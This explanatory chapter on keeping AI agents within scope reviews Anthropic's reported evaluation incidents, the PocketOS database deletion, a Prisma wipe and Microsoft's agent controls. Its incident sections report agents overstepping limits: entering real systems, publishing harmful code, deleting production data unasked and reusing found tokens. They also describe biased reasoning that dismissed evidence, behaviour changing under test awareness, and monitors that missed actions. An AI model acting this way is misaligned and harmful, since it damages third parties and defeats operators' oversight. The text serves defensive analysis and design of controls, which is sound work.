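When an agent asks for permission, it should include what it found in its check, so that the person answering can spot a mistake. A programmer might quickly say yes to "May I delete the old table?", but if the agent asks "Delete `orders_test_14`, 212 rows, on the staging server, last backup 02:00?", they can compare each detail with what they meant.

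## When an agent takes a live system for a simulation

Asking before acting protects a live system only if the agent suspects that the system is live. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's instructions described each test as a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet. The models found plenty of evidence that the systems were real, and each dealt with it differently.

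### Four security tests with an open connection

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic checked 141,006 runs and found three incidents, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, dating from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September.

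All four tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve hidden information, the flag, from another machine. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. Neither company knew that a misconfiguration had left the environments connected to the internet, and the instructions didn't specify which systems were in scope. The models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in released versions, because the tests measure what a model can do. Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work.

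| Model | What it took the real system for | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Another competitor's target inside a sealed replica | Entered one company's system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |
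| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Entered an outsider's machine and read one person's details | It used up its allowance of text |

The Opus 4.7 incident comprised four runs against the same company, and the table describes the most aggressive one.

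The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to end the task, but the command failed, as did seven later attempts. Anthropic considers this the least worrying of the incidents, partly because the model tried to stop, and has studied it less closely than the others. The model never described its surroundings as simulated. It assumed the machines it found belonged to the exercise, raised the possibility that they didn't in only 1% of its reasoning passages, and never asked whether it was allowed to enter them.

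### How Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that the public software registry it had reached looked like the real internet, and that publishing harmful code there would be a real attack and wrong. One step later it decided that the registry was simulated. It didn't recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections, and it took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that they were staged. When security companies' scanners installed its software, it treated the scanners as scripted characters.

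Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run on its own, to test whether the model could recognise evidence of a real system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly identified evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the output as simulated in 72% and did not address whether it was real in 27%.

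Part of that gap may be reasonable. The copies saw the outputs without the earlier context, which included the instruction that there was no internet access, and a model that trusts its operator should start out sceptical. But its scepticism should weaken as evidence builds up. Suppose an agent begins by giving a 1% chance that a system is real, and each independent clue is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After n clues, the odds that the system is real are

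(1/99) × 4ⁿ,

which gives a probability of 39% after three clues, 72% after four and 91% after five. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. The calculation breaks down if the agent decides that the simulation is a perfect copy of the internet, because every clue is then equally likely either way and no amount of evidence can change its mind.

Anthropic also used resampling, restarting a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often after editing what it had just seen. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of restarts, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of them with or without the new evidence. It abandoned the original route in every restart only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet.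 Even then, in 22% of restarts it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of restarts when the last thing it had read was a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. That fell to 55% after one more turn and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects the model carried on partly because it had already started.

Its answers to questions changed in a similar way. Shortly after it committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world, but almost none did by the time it published the software. When researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, the rate of acknowledgement rose from 13% to 27%. When it admitted some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back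 in only 7%.

Anthropic then looked for doubts that the model hadn't written down. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns a model's internal activity into a written description. For 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the description suggested that the environment was real. A second tool found that words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" were slightly more active inside the model when it wrote that the environment was simulated (11.6% of positions) than in comparable passages (8.2%). Anthropic calls these results weak evidence because the first tool's descriptions can include made-up details and the second tool produces only scores for single words. The resampling results are stronger evidence because they compare what the model did under different conditions and don't depend on knowing what it believed.

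Anthropic also ran a monitoring system over the record. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the actions as if nothing real was at risk. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Claude Code's auto mode, whose classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, possibly because that run looked like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier has instructions to allow.

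### A careful test with the wrong answer

The internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, did check whether its surroundings were real. Its assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the missing target, the model reached the internet. It spent about 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) testing what it had reached, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

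The model had mixed evidence about whether it was on the real internet. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known storage site was missing and some replies seemed too fast to have come from far away. A separate copy of the model, shown the same items one at a time, judged that 66% of them pointed to the real internet, while the model in the run judged that 31% did. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model repeated the error 75% of the time, deciding that it was in a simulation. When questioned later, it always admitted at least some bias.

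The model went on to enter a real company's system. Hundreds of actions later, it recognised the company's name, declared it out of scope and stopped. In replays of up to ten actions from that point, however, it backed off only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, the chance that it would stop within 100 would be

1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%.

If its decisions depended on one another, as Anthropic says they may, it might have carried on indefinitely.

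The model never backed off when researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, but always did when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real. In another experiment, they gave it unambiguous evidence during its testing stage that the internet was real. It left those targets alone every time, but then always began searching for others that might be simulated, so it could have mistaken another real system for a simulation.

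Researchers had more success when they changed the instructions to say that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When they restarted the model at the point where its target disappeared, it gave up within four turns every time. When they restarted it during its tests of the internet, after it had done much more work, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time.

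### Knowing that a system is real and knowing that one may act on it

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake by assuming it was authorised to access a system it had recognised as real. Its fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company, and when it couldn't find the flag in the exercise, it found the real company's website. It wrote that the website was real and held the details of 433 real users. When Anthropic asked it at various points, it said the company was real 89% of the time and that it was authorised to access the system 75% of the time. It reasoned that the site must be part of the exercise because the site was reachable and the names matched.

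Recognising a live system therefore wasn't enough to protect it, because an agent also has to know whether it may act there. Anthropic tested the two kinds of knowledge separately by restarting Opus 4.7 near the point where it found the company and adding one piece of information at a time.

| Information added | Accessed the company's system | Went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 20.8% |
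| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 16.7% |
| A banner on the company's system prohibiting access | 23% | 2.1% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

"Went beyond reading" covers attempts to change data, get past a login or scan the system. More proof that the company was real made little difference because the model already accepted that it was. The banner reduced these more serious actions by about 90%, and the operator's message stopped them.

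The model could work out that it lacked permission, but it raised ownership or authorisation unprompted in only 1.5% of the replays. When researchers asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, the model always acknowledged that it had none.

The online shop should therefore tell its agent both which system it is using and what it may do there. A banner that reads "live order database" only identifies the system, whereas "agents may read but not change this database" also states the rule. The shop's agent is allowed to send customers' address corrections for approval even though the database is real, and is not allowed to send e-mail from staging even though staging is a test system. If it assumed that real systems were forbidden and test systems were allowed, it would get both cases wrong. Since Mythos 5 lost track of its scope within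 a few turns, the shop should also repeat the rule in the output the agent reads just before it acts.

### How Anthropic's account changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had received false information and that security exercises often contain realistic details, so it was arguably reasonable for the models to treat a realistic target as part of the exercise. It also noted that the newest of the three models stopped when it recognised a real system, which fitted a pattern of more advanced models behaving better.

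By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to failures of operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment called these model problems biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier claims about what the models had believed, because it had based them only on what the models wrote.

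The September account is better supported than the July one. A false instruction can't explain what Opus 4.7 did, since it accepted that the company was real, or the many restarts in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that its target might be real and went ahead. The internal model's decision to stop looked encouraging in July but turned out to be rare. The July account was still right that the most direct remedy is isolation. Neither company had checked every route to the internet beforehand, and Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Anthropic also describes the models' aims as narrow, because they kept working on the assigned exercise and didn't try to hide what they had done.

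METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published its findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses a different document and is based on that document alone, so it isn't an independent check on the incidents.

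A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the closest thing to an outside check. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project by deceiving its maintainer, although AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. AISI had enabled internet access on purpose, so misconfiguration can't explain this case. The model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

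In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated that exercise for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results, so it probably isn't specific to Anthropic's training.

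### Whether newer models behave better

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and ran several models on them. In one simulation, the only way to find the flag was to go outside the stated scope. In a second set of scenarios, the models worked on ordinary programming, data and operations tasks rather than security ones. They couldn't finish these tasks without testing or breaking the boundary of their sandbox.

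| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 is far worse than the others in the security exercise, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often. An organisation choosing a model for operations work should give more weight to the last column, since its agent will encounter broken tasks more often than hacking contests.

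Anthropic warns against reading the rates in the security exercise as accident rates. An AI auditor ran the simulations and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often agents doing real work face an impossible task with unclear limits. The models may also have noticed that they were in a simulation. In every run with severe harm, the model treated at least part of the scenario as fake in its reasoning. Mythos 5 dismissed the whole environment as fake in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

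The lower rates for the newer models could therefore mean that the models have become more careful, or that they are better at recognising a test and behaving well in it. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The harmful runs give some support to the first, because in them recognising the simulation was associated with worse behaviour, and the newer models did less harm even when they had concluded that the environment was fake. But these runs can't show whether a model behaved well in other runs because it had noticed the test without mentioning it. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was less prone to escape in controlled tests, but the same uncertainty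 applies to that result.

Anthropic didn't find a single cause for the biased reasoning. One possibility is that models train mostly in simulations, so they learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it because the website or application was fake. In one example, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. The card was in fact fake, as the model had assumed, but the habit is dangerous if it carries over to real systems.

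Training can also reduce the problem. Anthropic built some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but left them out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. It now considers that a mistake. A version trained with a wider set of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

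### Clear labels and realistic tests

Operators want an agent to identify its environment so that it takes more care with live systems, but evaluators want a test that the agent can't distinguish from real use. Otherwise, they learn only how it behaves when it recognizes that nothing is at stake. A model's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness.

The two aims conflict over labels. Suppose the shop puts a distinctive banner on every live system and nowhere else. The agent can then recognize a test by the missing banner. If the shop also puts the banner on its tests, the banner no longer proves that a system is live. If one in ten of the banners the agent sees is on a test, a banner can justify only 90% confidence that a system is live, and an agent looking for a reason to continue can cite the other 10%.

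Evaluators can't yet count on their tests to pass as real. Mythos Preview distinguished real sessions from imitations with 78% success, well above chance. AISI names evaluation awareness as an important limitation of its results, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Reading a model's written reasoning gives only a rough measure of the awareness, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

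Tests built from records of real use avoid part of the problem because their details are genuine. The developers' replays of coding sessions are built this way, and so are replays of the incidents. In the incident replays, Anthropic restarted newer models at the points where the original models were about to do harm, and estimated how often the newer models declined to proceed on the next turn.

| Recorded run | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
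|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | Just under 50% | 82% |

Opus 5 always declined in one record and almost never in another, so a safety claim based on a single incident could be badly wrong. Replays are also limited because the model inherits another model's decisions and has only one turn to reject them. A simulation lets the model make every decision from the start but may look artificial. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 under both methods, which is stronger evidence of improvement than either result alone. Compared with Opus 4.7, Mythos 5.1 declined more often in the replays but did severe harm in more of Anthropic's simulated security exercises (33% versus 22%).

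Evaluators also have to decide how much weight to give bad behaviour when the model has correctly identified a simulation. Anthropic finds it less worrying if details of the environment revealed the simulation, but is still concerned when a model infers that a simulation makes aggressive actions acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their approach is safer for an organisation deciding where an agent may act, because models have also mistaken real systems for simulations.

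### Telling an agent that it is only in a test

All four of Anthropic's incidents began with an instruction telling the agent that it was in a simulation without internet access. Such an instruction can't make an environment safe. When it's false, as it was here, it gives the agent a reason to dismiss evidence of danger. Even when it's true, the agent's behaviour may reveal little about how it would act on live systems.

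The shop would be wrong to tell its agent that staging is only a test and that nothing there matters, because staging can still e-mail real customers. It would be better to list the systems the agent may use, without saying whether they are real: "Work only on the table `orders_test_14` on the staging server. If the task leads anywhere else, stop and report it." Anthropic similarly suggested in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

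Instructing an agent to stay within its scope whether or not a system is real also eases the conflict between operators and evaluators. An agent that follows this instruction doesn't need to identify the environment correctly, and an evaluator can use the same wording in a test as in live work. Realistic tests are still needed, because an agent might follow the rule only when it suspects that somebody is checking.

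An agent that is unsure whether a system is live should treat it as live, even if it thinks that unlikely, as with an untagged database. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was a real outside system. The model answered 5%, then lowered the figure to between 1% and 2% when asked why it was going ahead anyway. Even 1% is far above 1 in 1,200, the probability at which refusing a deletion starts to cost the shop less than allowing it.

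The agent also needs a working way to stop. The internal model usually kept going when it had no way to end the task, but once it could give up without penalty, it did so every time, at the point where its target disappeared. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times and couldn't. The shop should give its agent a command that ends the task and alerts a person, test that command before the agent needs it, and accept "I couldn't do this within my limits" as a valid result.

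## Enforcing the limit with credentials, networks and checks at the target

A clear scope and a working way to stop help only if the agent follows its instructions. To make a limit hold when the agent is wrong about which environment it is in, an organisation has to enforce it somewhere the agent can't change, which can be the agent's credential, the network between the agent and other systems, or the target system. In April 2026 PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, had no effective limit in any of these places.

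### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company rented its servers and storage from Railway, a cloud platform. On Friday 24 April, the agent built into the code editor Cursor was doing a routine task in staging, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

1. The agent met a credential mismatch in staging.
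2. Without asking anyone, it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that holds a database's files.
3. It looked for an API token, which works as a program's password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway's API a single command, `volumeDelete`, with the token and the volume's identifier.
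5. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own actions is weak evidence of what caused them, but this one fits the command, which contained a string of letters and digits but no environment name.

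The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. By Monday Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

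Each control below would have prevented the deletion or made it much easier to undo.

| What made the loss possible | Control that would have helped |
|---|---|
| The agent could read the token | Keep tokens where the agent can't open them |
| The token had a long life | Let it expire once the domain work is done |
| The token worked everywhere and for every operation | Issue one for staging only, or for domains only |
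| The agent's machine could reach Railway's API | Block the API during tasks that don't need it |
| The API accepted a deletion from anyone with the token | Require a second person's confirmation |
| The deletion took effect at once | Delay it and allow an undo |
| The backups disappeared with the volume | Keep a copy in an account the token can't reach |

### The dispute over blame

Crane blamed Cursor, but he blamed Railway more. His main complaint about Railway was that every token was in effect an administrator's password. Railway's Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already limit a token to a workspace, a project or a single environment. However, the token-creation page made the broadest kind the easiest to create.

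A token limited to staging would have stopped the agent. But the token types Abdelwahab lists restrict only where a token works, not which operations it can perform. If Crane had created a token for managing domains in production, the agent could presumably still have used it to delete the production volume.

They also disagreed about the backups. Crane pointed to Railway's warning that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab answered that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. But for more than 30 hours Railway couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything, so the off-site copy didn't help the rental firms on Saturday.

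In *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), a Railway spokesperson said a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called a legacy endpoint, an old route into the API. That route lacked the 48-hour delay that Railway's dashboard applied to deletions. On 13 April another customer had already deleted the wrong production volume, and a Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the command deletes immediately and permanently, as the API documentation stated. Railway added the delay to the endpoint only after the PocketOS case, eleven days later.

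Tom's Hardware found no public account of the incident from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane complained that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands and that the agent had also broken PocketOS's own project rules. Cursor's documentation was more cautious. *Agent Security*, which predates the incident, states that terminal commands need the user's approval by default. In it, Cursor declines to call its list of pre-approved commands a security control and advises against the "Run Everything" mode. Crane doesn't say which mode PocketOS used.

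Cursor has since made a classifier the default check on commands outside the approved list, according to its *LLM safety and controls*. Such a classifier might have stopped the agent, because nobody had asked it to delete anything. But the classifier couldn't have determined from the identifier that the volume was in production, because only Railway held that information.

Others blamed PocketOS. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production. Crane says nobody made that decision, because the agent used a token that Crane thought could only edit domains. A user in Railway's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* thought customers would be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key in a random file. This is sound advice, but people do leave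 keys in files, and an agent can search a whole disk for one in seconds.

PocketOS couldn't have added a delay to Railway's API, but it could have kept a recent backup with another provider and stored the token where the agent couldn't reach it. The online shop should likewise separate the controls it can run itself from those its providers run, and assume that the providers' controls may be missing.

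### The credential

A credential for an agent should work in one environment, permit few actions and expire soon. The shop's agent needs a staging password that the live database rejects, and a separate login to the live database that can read orders but not change them.

Some providers now offer access this narrow. *Operate with confidence* (Eubank, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) describes a read-only tool from Supabase, which hosts databases, that lets coding agents search a live project's logs. Other providers don't offer such narrow access, Prisma Postgres among them. *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) reports that its customers can't restrict a database password to certain tables or to reading, so anyone with the password can read and write the whole database. If the shop used such a database, it would have to put a small program of its own between the agent and the data to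 hold the password and accept only a few kinds of request.

A program of this kind can also enforce limits on payments. Brooker (2026) gives the example of a fixed rule, enforced outside the agent, that allows one refund per order, up to the purchase price. The rule holds even if a hostile message persuades the agent to try to break it. But the agent could still refund a month of orders once each at full price, which is the shop's worst case and would cost it £150,000. The shop therefore also needs a daily total, say £500, above which the program refuses refunds.

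Expiry matters because stored credentials pile up. In October 2026 attackers broke into Railway and decrypted customers' stored environment variables, which often include passwords. They reached at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). No agent caused this breach, but expiry helps with agents too, because an expired password is useless both to an attacker and to an agent that finds it in a file. Replacing a password helps only if the old one stops working, and Datta warns that creating a new Prisma Postgres password leaves the old one valid.

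A stricter approach is to let the agent use a credential without ever holding it. Microsoft does this with Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. Its engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe the method in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026):

1. A program in the agent's sandbox, such as the code-sharing tool `git`, asks for a credential in the usual way.
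2. It receives a handle, a meaningless string that works only through Microsoft's proxy, a server that all outgoing requests must pass through.
3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to the current tool call, that the destination and operation match what the system authorised, and that nobody has used the handle before.
4. If every check passes, the proxy adds a real, short-lived credential to the request and sends it on.

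An agent would gain nothing by copying a handle into a file, because the handle stops working after one request. The proxy doesn't protect secrets that arrive as ordinary data, such as a password in a log that the agent reads. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes these secrets before the model receives them.

### The network

If staging has no route to the live order database, an agent in staging that finds the database's password can't use it. Docker, which makes container software, builds its agent sandboxes on this principle. Docker's *Default security posture* describes a sandbox that blocks outgoing web traffic unless a rule allows it. The sandbox also blocks every other kind of connection, including the kind programs normally use to log in to a database, and all traffic to private addresses, where companies tend to keep their internal systems.

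The network rules for such a sandbox can allow too much. Docker warns that its default list of allowed sites includes broad patterns such as `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services an agent doesn't need. The sandbox also lets the agent read everything in the project folder, including any token saved there.

Network rules work best where staging and production have different addresses. The shop can put its two databases on separate private networks with no connection between them, and cut staging off from the live e-mail service. Railway's customers couldn't have separated the environments this way, because they managed both through one API at one address. A rule that let PocketOS's agent reach Railway to repair staging would have let it delete production too. Something has to inspect each request, not just its destination, to separate environments that share an address. Microsoft's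 proxy does this when it allows `git` to reach one repository on a site but not another.

### The target

The target is the last place to stop a wrong command, and the only place where a check can cover every route to the system. It also has information the agent lacks. For example, a cloud provider has a record of which volume a live service is using.

Deletion protection makes the provider refuse to delete a system until somebody turns the protection off. Chandler reports that Grigorev turned it on in both Terraform and AWS after losing his course site. As with tags, only an administrator's login that the agent can't use should have permission to change this setting.

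Delayed deletion takes the system offline but keeps the data for a fixed period. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out a deletion requested through its API, and it delays deleting the backups too. In the earlier shop example, losing the live database and its backup costs £404,000. If an engineer cancels the deletion after two hours, the shop loses only two hours of trade, or about £6,000.

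The delay has to be longer than it takes somebody to notice the deletion. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes because PocketOS had stopped working. If an agent deleted the shop's tax archive on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours would run out on Sunday, before anyone was back at work. A week or more would suit data that people rarely open.

A target can also refuse connections from unexpected callers. The live order database might accept connections only from the shop's web servers and the one service that changes the database's structure, so a login from a programmer's laptop would fail even with the correct password. Refusing agents in particular is harder if they use people's logins. Abdelwahab explains that Railway handled the agent's request just as it would one from an automated release job, because both carry a valid token.

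According to Microsoft's *azure sre agent*, the company has given its agent a separate identity, so an administrator can grant it fewer permissions than any employee has. Railway's set-up page still shows coding agents working "signed in as you". The target can't distinguish an agent connected this way from its user, so it couldn't enforce a rule against deletions by agents.

A credential limit, a network rule and a check at the target protect the shop better together than any one of them does alone. If each failed one time in ten, independently, all three would fail together one time in 1,000. The failures aren't independent if an administrator's key is left in the project folder, because anyone who has it may be able to issue new credentials, open the network and switch off deletion protection.

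### A live database in the shadow field

On 28 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 emptied a developer's live database with a routine command and valid credentials. The developer had connected the agent directly to a personal website's Supabase database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure on its own. Antipov (2026) describes the incident in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, a Russian news report whose title quotes the agent's admission of fault.

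The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, the comparison command that also destroyed Wisp's data. Older versions of Prisma empty a disposable shadow database without asking, then replay the project's saved migrations in it to work out what the real database should look like. Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but some hosting companies don't allow that, so the user has to supply an address, and the agent supplied the address of the live database.

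Prisma dropped all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an out-of-date set of migrations. The site lost almost 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and its users, reviews and likes. Prisma did not recreate the tables for blog posts and API keys, even as empty ones, because the old migrations did not include them. The agent then stopped and reported what it had done. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026).

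Several of the controls that would have saved PocketOS would not have helped here. The developer had given the agent the password, so keeping stray tokens out of its reach would have made no difference. Nor would a delay on deleting volumes, since only the volume's contents had changed. A narrower credential would probably have worked. Comparing two database structures requires only reading the live one, so the developer could have given the agent a read-only login for that database and full rights on an empty one. With the read-only login in the shadow field, the database would have rejected the command to drop its tables.

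### Prisma 8

Prisma responded by removing the dangerous operations from its tool. Madden explains that in Prisma 8, a project keeps a contract, a file that records every table and field the application depends on. Prisma plans a migration by comparing two versions of the contract, without connecting to any database. It therefore needs no shadow database, so nobody can enter the wrong address for one.

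Prisma 8 also has no reset command. Its command for updating a development database, `db update`, stops if a change would destroy data and lists the operations responsible. An agent can still approve those operations with the option `-y`, but no others. Earlier versions had an option that accepted any data loss.

The third change is a marker stored in each database that records which version of the contract the database matches. Every migration specifies the version it starts from and the version it produces. Suppose the shop's staging database is at version 14 and its production database is at version 12. A migration from 14 to 15 will run in staging, but if the settings file points at production by mistake, Prisma detects that 12 doesn't match 14 and stops before changing anything.

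A wrong address in the settings will not always lead to a refusal, although Madden says it will, because the marker identifies a version and not a particular database. After the shop's nightly refill, the staging and production databases are both at version 12, so a migration from 12 to 13 meant for rehearsal in staging will also run in production if the address is wrong. To catch that mistake, the shop would need a second marker that names the environment and that the nightly refill does not overwrite.

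Prisma 8 also can't stop an agent that bypasses it. Madden concedes that no tool can prevent a process with the database's password from connecting directly and running any command. Prisma would report the altered structure at its next check, after the damage. The company plans to address this with a Migration Runner, a service that would make a backup and apply the migration itself, so that neither the developer nor the agent would need the password. When Madden announced it in July, it had not yet been released and was to cover only databases that Prisma hosts.

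Madden's employer makes the product, and Madden reports no trials of it with agents. Removing the shadow database is still a convincing fix for the July accident, because the mistaken command no longer has a place for the address. But the claim that Prisma 8 makes databases safe to hand to an agent needs more evidence.

### The environment as the policy

Four incidents of this kind with Azure SRE Agent, none involving an attacker, led Microsoft to the principle that "the environment is the policy". If an environment permits an action, an agent will eventually take it, by accident or because somebody has tricked it. Instructions can make the action less likely, but only a control that the agent can't inspect or alter can prevent it.

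| What the agent did | How Microsoft responded |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt its own login procedure when a token expired, and saved the new tokens | Moved the harness and the credentials out of the agent's reach |
| Sent a test image to a public website to have the text read | Blocked outgoing traffic by default |
| Copied a customer's password into its memory, with a note never to use it | Began piloting a filter for secrets |
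| Shut down a virtual machine after completing three of five safety checks | Required a person's approval for every change |

The agent now runs its code in its own virtual machine, where it can install programs and change files freely. The software that issues credentials and enforces the rules runs elsewhere. In production, the agent can read freely, needs approval for any change, and can't delete anything. Microsoft considers these rules safe but crude, because they treat restarting a test server like shutting down a critical one. Microsoft is building a separate guard that scores each action by the operation, the target, and how recent and complete the supporting evidence is.

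The last layer depends on who is giving the agent instructions. Many employees may share one agent, and someone with few rights could otherwise use it to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. Microsoft therefore sets the available tools, memory and credentials based on the user. Sub-agents are less fully separated. A consultant who writes as msandbu (2026) notes in *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories* that they share the main agent's identity, so a target can't easily accept one and refuse another.

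Microsoft recently found a gap in its own limits, where an agent could carry out an action blocked in one tool by using another that skipped the check. The shop should look for the same fault in its limits by listing every route to each result it wants to prevent. An agent could delete the live orders, for example, through the database, through the control plane, or by merging a change that deploys automatically.

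### Whether tight limits stop useful work

Critics of tight scoping object that an agent with few permissions can't finish a real job. In *You're starving your agent*, Freestyle, which sells cloud infrastructure for agents, argues that agents on personal computers do well because they have a full operating system and access to services their users have already logged in to, which cloud agents usually lack. In *What Happens When You Give your Agent Maximum Freedom*, Zunic describes an agent that used a general programming tool to find its crashed browser process and write code to restart it. Nobody had told it to do this, and Zunic doubts that anyone would have thought to allow for it in advance.

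Microsoft partly agrees. It calls restriction "only half the answer" and says that a person who must approve every meaningful step is still operating the system one click at a time.

Zunic's agent repaired its broken browser, and Microsoft's rebuilt the login after its token expired. PocketOS's agent was also trying to repair something. This resourcefulness makes agents useful, and it caused harm only when the repair extended beyond the agent's own workspace. An agent in Microsoft's design could still restart its browser, because that happens inside the virtual machine. The objection is therefore strong against taking away an agent's general tools, but much weaker against limiting which outside systems it can change.

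Some jobs need more access partway through. Zed says its code editor starts agents with tight limits and lets them request extra privileges temporarily. The user sees which privileges the agent wants and why. Agents can't request write access to the folder where `git` keeps its own files, because a script placed there could later run outside the sandbox. Microsoft has announced controls that let a security team reduce access during a task, so that an agent can keep reading data but not change it, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026).

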